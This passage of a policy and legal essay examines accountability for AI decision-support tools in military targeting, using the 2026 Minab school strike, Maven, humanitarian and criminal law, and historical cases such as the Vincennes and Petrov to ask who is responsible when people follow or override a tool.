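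The US Department of Defense adopted a similar principle in February 2020, calling for auditable methods and data sources and for staff who understand the technology. It is unclear how much the principle affects practice today, because the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 puts speed first and treats much earlier thinking about responsible AI as idealism.

The Pentagon's most detailed policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software, require logging, and name one accountable person for each attack that relies on the software.

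The directive seems likely to be revised, but the revision may not include any of this. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and his examples were drones that look for mines and interceptors based in space.

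Hegseth told the Senate in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law holds commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. A log that recorded only the commander's name and the time of approval would be consistent with Hegseth's statement, even if the commander had spent three seconds on the decision.

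### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawks killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts reach nearly 200.

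The best-established fact is that the building was visibly a school. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances had separated it from the neighbouring military base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

There is also strong evidence that the missiles were American, though the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Less than two weeks after the strike, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early Pentagon finding of an American "targeting error". In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The UN mission concluded in September that there were reasonable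 grounds to believe American forces were responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

Why they aimed at the school is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. These officials say the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), also from Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the targeting database, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

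The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering data by hand. Its replacement is years late. The New York Times found that targeting staff had used images of the site that were seven years out of date. If that is right, a rule that blocked any target with images more than a year old would have blocked this one. It might also have blocked many legitimate targets, since the military took more than a year to update critical information when it set out to refresh several thousand old targets in North Korea.

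The UN mission gives a different reason for the strike. According to the mission's report, described in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, because a report that a commander was there would seem more believable to someone whose database still listed the site as a naval facility. But they imply different failures, since updating the database would not have corrected a false report about the commander's location.

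AI's role is the least certain. Officials told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why they expected this. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, correctly points out that none of this establishes that an AI system independently chose the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

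The wrong label could explain the strike even if AI played no part. People had missed or failed to correct it for years before the rush to prepare the first day's targets. Software may still have made the error harder to catch. According to the officials, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. If staff also believed that the software was checking for old data, they had less reason to check the data themselves.

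| Question | Evidence so far | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missiles hit the school? | Strong evidence that they were American | Launch log and aim points |
| Was the database entry out of date? | Anonymous officials, whose account fits the satellite images | The entry's full edit history |
| Was the reason an old label or a report about a commander? | Accounts differ | The intelligence attached to the nomination |
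| Did software select the school or rank it highly? | Not established | Maven's version, inputs and outputs when the site became a recommended target |
| Did staff see how old the images were? | Not established | What their screens showed |
| How carefully did people check the target? | Anonymous officials describe haste | Initial judgments, review times and any objections |

If the military kept the records in the table, investigators could say a great deal about what happened, although President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to. They would need the software as it was in February because, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A warning from the current version would not show that anyone saw one at the time.

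They would also need old records. Under a six-month minimum like the EU's, a unit could have deleted its logs from the day of the strike by the end of August, before the UN mission published its findings. The analyst's remark was almost seven years old when the missiles hit. Militaries should therefore keep records describing a site for as long as it is on a target list, and logs of a strike until every investigation into it has ended.

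An audit trail should also record how people reviewed the target. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. CENTCOM reportedly vetted targets before the war. If the school was among them, the notes should show whether anybody looked at a recent image. Officials said no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, after Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's team from ten people to one. It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error.

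### Who gets to see the records

The Pentagon's inspector general, who is independent of the commands that carry out strikes, reviewed the military's civilian-harm work in May 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, discusses that review alongside a congressional hearing on 16 September. An inspector general can normally demand classified records, so the office could plausibly audit targeting logs. However, American law lets the defence secretary block an inquiry into sensitive operations, provided the secretary's reasons go to Congress.

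Witnesses at the September hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, which is a good argument for recording what the approver saw and did as well as the approval itself. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing notice, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds the software, so the hearing could not establish what the existing logs contain.

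Members of Congress have had trouble getting information. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democrats wrote to defence officials in September about possible errors in AI-assisted operations. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. There was still no official explanation of the strike by late November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

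The main Pentagon investigation went to CENTCOM for review in April, and for months officials have described it as nearly complete. In October, advisers to Hegseth said they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, as it still does.

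## Who answers in law for the final decision

When the Pentagon releases its report on Minab, lawyers will want to know what people did to check the target before they fired. Software has no legal duties, so Maven's performance matters in law only as evidence about the people who relied on it, bought it or built it. International humanitarian law governs the attack, criminal law covers individual guilt, and the law of state responsibility covers whether the country has to make amends. A strike can breach humanitarian law even if nobody has committed a crime.

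### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. However, Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the protocol's rule on verifying targets likely to be customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

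Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. These are objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. A water tanker normally doesn't, but one that supplies an enemy battalion might, because of its use. In the launcher case, the tool's label therefore doesn't settle whether the vehicle is a lawful target, because even if the tool correctly labels it a tanker, somebody still has to find out whom it serves.

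Articles 50 and 52 also require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if their status is in doubt. If there is doubt about an object normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is not contributing to military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The American military's law of war manual once stated that customary law contained no such presumption. Under the version in force since July 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

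Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This can cover the staff who prepare a target as well as the commander who approves it. Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. If staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but pilots then bomb from too high to tell it from civilian factories nearby, the first check has achieved little. With software like Lavender, the duty would apply when somebody chooses which features mark a man as a fighter, long before an analyst opens his file.

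Even if a target is correctly identified, Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC treats this as a separate condition, which applies even when the target is lawful. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that decision support systems will reduce this judgment to a calculation. Some armed forces already use a cutoff value for expected civilian deaths. Software can help to estimate how many people are in a house, but whether a given number of deaths is excessive depends on the military advantage. Five deaths might be excessive in an attack on one low-ranking fighter but not in an attack on a launcher that is about to fire on a city.

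Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The tool's contrary label can therefore matter even if it appears after the commander gives the order.

### What is feasible and what is reasonable

States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which may include delay, danger to the attacker's own troops or the escape of real targets. Most rules of humanitarian law do not allow this kind of weighing. For example, a state cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by arguing that sparing them would have been too burdensome.

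A unit under rocket fire may have only seconds to check a target, and the law allows for that. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot use time pressure it deliberately created to excuse a missing precaution. This argument is persuasive for planned campaigns. If 20 reviewers have under three minutes for each target because their headquarters wants 5,000 reviewed a day, the headquarters could ask for fewer. It might reply that the delay would let launchers fire, which is a military disadvantage under Wolf's test. But it would have to show that this was likely, and a high daily total of reviewed targets does not show that.

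The reasonable commander standard tests a decision against the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces the idea to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. While retreating through northern Norway in late 1944, he ordered his troops to destroy homes and infrastructure because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, but in 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because the danger as it appeared to him could have justified the order. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

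But a commander's sincere belief is not enough. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. For a commander with a decision support system, that information includes the tool's output and whatever the commander knows about its accuracy.

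### Following or overriding the tool

The table applies the standard to four cases in which the commander orders an attack. It assumes that the tanker serves only civilians.

| Commander's decision | Tool's label | Vehicle | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right output | Launcher | Launcher | The target was lawful, but there may still have been a failure to verify it |
| Followed a wrong output | Launcher | Tanker | Depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the label and what other checks were feasible |
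| Overrode a wrong output | Tanker | Launcher | The target was lawful, but the commander still needed good grounds for rejecting the label |
| Overrode a right output | Tanker | Tanker | Depends on whether the commander had good grounds for rejecting the label |

A commander who attacks without checking the target and happens to hit a launcher has in principle breached the duty to verify, but hardly anyone would investigate because no civilian was harmed.

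A commander who decides not to attack breaks none of these rules, because they limit attacks and do not require them. A commander who ignores a correct "launcher" label and lets the vehicle go may have disobeyed orders or endangered their own troops, but has not breached the rules on targeting. The legal risk in ignoring the tool therefore comes mainly from ignoring its warnings that a target may be civilian.

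In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. The committee also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

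A commander who follows a wrong output could make a similar argument. It would be strongest if the tool had performed well in similar conditions and an analyst had separately reached the same view, and much weaker if the commander knew that the tool often failed. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must disregard a system whose outputs are consistently wrong, and stop using it as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability. They say this applies even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use. They also argue that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel, because officers at several levels approve the targets.

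In October 2015, an American gunship crew overrode a correct output from their targeting system and attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The American investigation found that the system had first pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description of their target and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft later returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stuck with their visual identification.

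The system was a navigation aid, not AI, but the same problem could arise with Maven. The crew had good reason to distrust a system that had just sent them to a field, but less reason to ignore it once it pointed to a real building. The disagreement should have prompted another check. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

### Whether the commander must consider the tool's warning

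No international court has ruled on whether a commander must take account of a decision support system's warning when it contradicts the analyst. The existing rules suggest that commanders must do so if they know of the warning and have reason to think the tool is accurate. A commander who refuses to look at such a warning is hardly making reasonable use of the available information, as the *Galić* judges required.

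Wolf's test for feasibility supports this. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, heeding every warning from the tool would spare 81 vehicles that the analyst had mistaken for launchers, but would also mean missing nine launchers. Reading a label takes seconds, so an armed force would struggle to argue that reading it was not feasible.

One objection is that the tool's record in the desert may mean little in snow. Another is that the commander may have no way of knowing why the tool disagrees. Trabucco and Larsen also warn that the quantity of output could overwhelm staff. If courts treated every ignored warning as negligence, commanders might follow the tool to protect themselves, which would remove the human judgment the law relies on.

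These are mostly reasons against a duty to obey the tool. A commander can consider a warning and still reject it, for example because the tool does badly in snow or the analyst has pointed out four launch tubes in a clear image. The objection about quantity is harder to answer, but an armed force could show the commander only the disagreements that affect whether a target is lawful.

It is also unclear whether information is "available" to a commander if it never got past an analyst's screen. The Belgrade committee's report, which Wolf quotes, expects commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A commander whose staff routinely leave out disagreements should therefore find it harder to plead ignorance, even though *Rendulic* might seem to protect commanders who did not know. The analyst who noted changes at the Minab site in 2019 used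 a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. If that account is correct, the failure may lie more with those who ran the two systems than with the officer who approved the strike.

### Whether there is a duty to use a tool

The same committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. Read literally, that phrase could include decision support software, but the committee's report was advice to a prosecutor and is not a judgment. The committee also left commanders and aircrews some discretion over which resources to use and how. No court has used the report to require AI.

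Under Wolf's approach, whether to use the software depends on which method makes fewer mistakes. Choosing the slower human method is itself a precaution if people misidentify fewer civilians as targets without the software, but the argument favours using the software if they make fewer such mistakes with it. On that test, Maven could not replace analysts, who are reportedly more accurate. It might still be worth using as an extra check if its mistakes differ enough from theirs.

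Any such duty would cover using software to verify targets, but not to find more of them. An armed force could use the tool for a second opinion on proposed targets and turn off the function that nominates new ones. If it used the time saved to attack more places, it could not cite the duty of precaution as a justification.

The prevailing view is that the law does not require states to acquire precision-guided weapons, but may require them to use those they have when this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The same reasoning would presumably apply to decision support software. A poor army would not breach the law by lacking it, but an army that had an accurate tool and did not use it might have to explain why.

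Lawyers disagree about whether these systems help or hinder compliance. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* concludes that armed forces can follow humanitarian law with AI at least as well as with other modern technology. Human Rights Watch thinks decision support can weaken the judgment that compliance requires. These views are compatible, because compliance that is possible with a well-tested tool and enough reviewers may not be achieved in war. JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, acknowledges the argument that rapidly generating targets conflicts with the duty of precaution. It replies that Israeli procedures include steps to confirm targets and reduce civilian harm. But the officers' accounts of 20-second reviews suggest that staff did not always follow those procedures.

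### When a mistake becomes a crime

A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists crimes such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but no separate crime of failing to take precautions.

Article 30 of the Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the person must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally understood this awareness as close to certainty. A commander who honestly believes that a tanker is a launcher does not intend to attack a civilian vehicle. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact removes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so wrongly trusting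 a tool, even carelessly, will often not be a crime.

Courts differ in how they treat recklessness, which lies between intent and negligence. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the vehicle is civilian and attacks without checking. The *Galić* judges held that wilfully attacking civilians can include recklessness, but not mere negligence. The International Criminal Court's stricter reading of Article 30 would make a conviction much harder, so the verdict could depend on which court's approach applied.

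Target lists make this harder. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, report that Lavender had an error rate of up to 10 percent. If an officer approved 100 names at that rate, about ten would be wrong, and the officer could be almost sure that at least one was. Yet the officer could also believe, for each name, that the man was probably a fighter. It is unclear whether near certainty about the whole list would count as knowledge for the individual attacks. If it did, any large campaign could become criminal, since even a 1 percent error rate would produce about ten mistakes in 1,000 strikes. A better test would be whether the officer knew of the errors and declined a feasible check that would have caught many of them. However, that is a test of recklessness, which Article 30 may not cover.

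Knowledge is easier to prove when staff have warned the commander about civilian deaths. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to analyse intercepted calls and estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. According to the reports Scharf and Bazzy cite, officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy argue that the use of AI complicates accountability here, but the tool only estimated where he was. Whether anyone committed a crime would depend mainly on what the officers knew about the people in those buildings, and whether they knew that the expected deaths were clearly excessive compared with the value of killing him.

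National law can punish conduct that the Rome Statute does not. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which could cover an officer who approved targets without making the required checks. After Kunduz, the American military said that the term "war crimes" typically refers to intentional acts. National courts may also be the only criminal courts available. Iran is not a party to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court could not try anyone over Minab unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

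### What a superior must know

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower threshold for military commanders whose subordinates commit crimes. A commander with effective control over the forces can be liable if they knew, or should have known, that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence.

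Command responsibility applies only if someone under the commander's control has committed a crime. If an analyst honestly mistook a tanker for a launcher, there is probably no crime for the commander to be liable for. The doctrine would be more useful if analysts knowingly approved civilians as targets and their superior ignored the signs. One such sign might be that analysts approved every file after only a few seconds.

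Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt this doctrine by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure that the system had been properly tested, monitor it and intervene when it went wrong, much as they train and supervise soldiers. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent of its own, so punishment would fall on the people involved. They prefer this approach to strict liability, under which commanders would answer for harm even if they had done nothing wrong.

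The proposal is not current law, but it has practical appeal because a commander who knows that a tool fails in snow should not be able to ignore this. Software cannot commit a war crime that requires intent, so there would still be no crime by a subordinate. To avoid this problem, judges would have to make commanders criminally liable for negligent targeting mistakes, and many states would presumably insist that only a treaty amendment could do that.

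### The state and its suppliers

A state can be responsible even if no individual is convicted. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. A state cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming a contractor's software, because its own forces carried out the attack.

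The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission applied state responsibility to an Eritrean air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998. Bombs fell near a school and killed civilians. In 2004 the commission found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, although it was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. A court could likewise find a state responsible for relying on an old database or giving reviewers too little time, without working out which officer was to blame.

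A state is not liable for every mistaken strike, because its duty is to do what is feasible. Victims may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and states usually have immunity in foreign courts. Payments often depend on politics instead. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its Belgrade embassy and $4.5 million for the victims and their families.

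Companies that build the tools are further from the attack, and the International Criminal Court cannot try them because it tries only individuals. It could normally convict an engineer of assisting a war crime only if the engineer acted for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit, and selling a product to an army does not by itself establish that purpose. Scharf and Bazzy would extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely, and command responsibility to developers and procurement officers. The first proposal needs a point of comparison for "more likely", because a tool that makes each strike more accurate may still increase the number of wrongful strikes if the force attacks more often. A procurement officer may also have no say in how commanders use the tool years later.

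Civil claims face obstacles too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims about defective designs, provided that the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Under the last condition, a company that knew its targeting software performed badly in desert terrain and concealed this could lose the protection. If it disclosed the problem, it could argue that the armed force accepted the risk.

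What suppliers and testers disclose also affects the commander's legal position. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the reasonable commander standard. If a report shows that a tool fails in snow but nobody passes it on, the commander's reliance on the tool is easier to excuse, and whoever withheld the report bears more responsibility. Blanchard and Bruun note that many people shape a system over its life, which can make it hard to trace an output to particular decisions. Keeping the test results and recording who accepted each known weakness would make this easier.

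### Reviewing the tool before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. There is no agreement on whether this covers software that only recommends targets. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar whose work Trabucco and Larsen discuss, proposes four tests:

- whether the system could make it harder for the state to comply with humanitarian law
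- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it supplies intelligence that people can act on, rather than merely presenting information
- whether it is meant to contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm or damage on the battlefield

Maven's target identification would probably meet all four criteria, whereas payroll software would meet none. Trabucco and Larsen reply that ordinary procurement already includes extensive testing and could include a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This could work, but testing that a product performs as promised doesn't necessarily show that people can use it lawfully. A tool could meet its accuracy requirement on test images and still give reviewers too little information to verify a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal review of these systems mandatory.

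### Policy still centres on weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the directive leaves out decision support systems because of a mistaken assumption that these systems preserve human judgment. They want the directive to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Congress's 2026 defence legislation set up a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models, and they call for more testing while the team does this work.

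The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly includes decision support systems and calls for testing, legal reviews and training to reduce automation bias. But it is not binding and creates no body to check whether states comply.

UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused on autonomous weapons. The working definition from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, does not cover a tool that leaves the attack to a person. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that drawing this distinction means underestimating systems that already identify, select and nominate targets.

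The UN General Assembly took up military AI more widely in December 2024, when Resolution 79/239 confirmed that international law applies to it and asked the secretary-general to collect views. In its April 2025 submission, the ICRC stressed the need to preserve human control and judgment, including when forces use decision support. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that legal responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but less agreement on how far a person may rely on one. They suggest that states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process or take no specific approach. The first option would use years of work on human control but could complicate already difficult negotiations.

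National policy can leave the same gap. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires military AI to comply with the law, including Article 36. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that Australian doctrine on targeting and the law of armed conflict still does not settle what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI-derived recommendation.

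## Is a person who ignores the tool fully responsible?

A commander can stay within the law and still deserve blame. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that people are to blame for an act only if they had control over it and either knew what they were doing or were in a position to find out. A sailor whose hand is forced onto a firing key has no control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it lacks knowledge, and is to blame only if there was reason to check.

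Suppose the commander in the launcher case ignores the tool's "water tanker" label, trusts the analyst and orders the attack. The commander clearly controlled the order. Whether they knew enough depends on whether they saw the label, how reliable they had reason to think the tool was, and what other evidence they had.

"Fully responsible" can mean that the commander has no excuse or that nobody else is to blame. One person's blame doesn't have to reduce another's. If two people push a boulder onto a road together, neither is only half to blame because the other helped. Similarly, a commander may have no excuse for ignoring a good warning, and the headquarters that allowed 30 seconds per target may also be to blame.

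### The person with the last word

Officials and suppliers who defend these tools usually hold the person who makes the final decision fully responsible. Palantir takes this position on Maven, and military doctrine supports a similar view. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine under which responsibility, authority and accountability belong to the commander. The practical argument for this view is that people who know they will answer for a decision have a reason to make it carefully.

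The best reply is that having the last word gives a person control over the order but not over the information behind it. Someone with 20 seconds to accept or reject a name has no time to read the file, and so has little control over whether the decision is a good one. This is a much stronger defence for a person who followed the tool than for one who ignored it. An officer who overrides a label has shown that they could reject it, so it is hard for them to claim that the software made the decision.

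### When a warning adds to the blame

Many people think it is worse to ignore a warning than to make the same mistake without one. In experiments described below, mock jurors tended to judge doctors this way. The reasoning is that someone who was warned knew about the risk. A driver who enters a flooded road in the dark may not realise the danger, but one who drives past a warning sign has taken the risk knowingly.

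But a warning should add blame only as far as it adds evidence. In the earlier example, a contrary label from a tool as accurate as the analyst cut the chance of a launcher to 10 percent, while one from a tool with Maven's reported accuracy made much less difference. A commander who ignores the more accurate tool is reckless unless there is strong evidence against its label. Ignoring the less accurate tool adds less blame, although the attack may be unjustified for other reasons.

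A known weakness of the tool, or evidence against this particular output, would help a commander in law and also morally justifies distrust. A commander who closes the panel without reading it, or who declares that they never trust computers, has neither reason and is to blame for not knowing whether the label was any good.

Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. "Culpable Ignorance", a 1983 article by Holly Smith, separates the earlier choice not to find out from the later act done in ignorance. The commander was wrong to close the panel, but it is harder to say whether the attack adds to the blame, since by then the commander sincerely believed the vehicle was a launcher. If it adds nothing, a commander who closes the panel and hits a tanker is no more to blame than one who closes it and hits a launcher. That seems right as a judgment of the commander's character, but the tanker driver's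 family would probably not accept it.

Distrust can also be selective. An officer who accepts the tool whenever it labels something a launcher, but dismisses it whenever it labels something a tanker, is looking for permission to attack rather than acting on real distrust of the tool. Reviewers can't see this from a single override, but they might from a log of several hundred decisions.

### Petrov's good reasons

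In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

Most of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He said that the system was new and he did not fully trust it. He also said that he doubted this alarm in particular, because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar showed nothing, but that he was far from certain.

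Petrov could have thought highly of the system and still doubted the alarm. Suppose the chance of an American attack at that moment was one in 100,000, and that such an alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. Even after the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why it takes very strong evidence to conclude that a rare event is happening.

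If the missiles had been real, Petrov's report would have delayed Soviet leaders by several minutes, and people might remember him as the man who missed the start of a war, even though his reasons would have been just as good. Philosophers call the influence of such chance outcomes on blame moral luck, and most people find it hard to resist. Moral judgments should still exclude it, as legal judgments do under the reasonable commander standard. A bad outcome is a reason to hold an inquiry, but it doesn't establish that the person was at fault.

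Petrov's superiors reportedly reprimanded him for gaps in his log, which he blamed on having a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He also thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people who built the system. If so, the reprimand had little to do with whether he had been right to distrust the system.

### The data nobody checked on the Vincennes

All 290 people on board Iran Air Flight 655 died when the Vincennes shot it down on 3 July 1988. Writers draw opposite lessons from the case. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

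The US Department of Defense's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. Aegis tracked the plane's position, speed and altitude, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. A sailor identified the plane as an F-14 fighter after picking up a military transponder code. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. A rule that let the tool veto an attack would not have saved the passengers by itself, because Aegis never labelled the plane civilian.

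Aegis correctly showed that the plane was climbing. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which showed the altitude increasing. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

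The captain, Will Rogers, controlled the order to fire, but his excuse is fairly strong. He didn't know that the plane was climbing, had learned of the plane less than four minutes earlier, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, and was relying on an experienced adviser. The adviser's excuse is weaker, because a glance at the data would have corrected him, but he didn't knowingly reject the data either. The inquiry's medical experts suggested that crew members had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack they expected, which the experts called "scenario fulfillment". Under that much stress, someone might look at the right number and still misread it.

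The inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. It concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Crowe thought the false altitude reports were unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, while General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crist had censured one officer, but the US Department of Defense withdrew the censure. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran because it had let an airliner fly into a battle.

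*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of accidents involving military software, examines the design of Aegis. The system displayed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. According to the study, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar equipment in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and ended up screaming at his boss about it. The inquiry's 153-page report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, though Crowe did recommend adding the indicator after the shootdown.

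### Whether a bad tool is an excuse

The crew seem less to blame for their mistake if a poor display made it likely. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, defends this view in general terms, arguing that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems because the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use.

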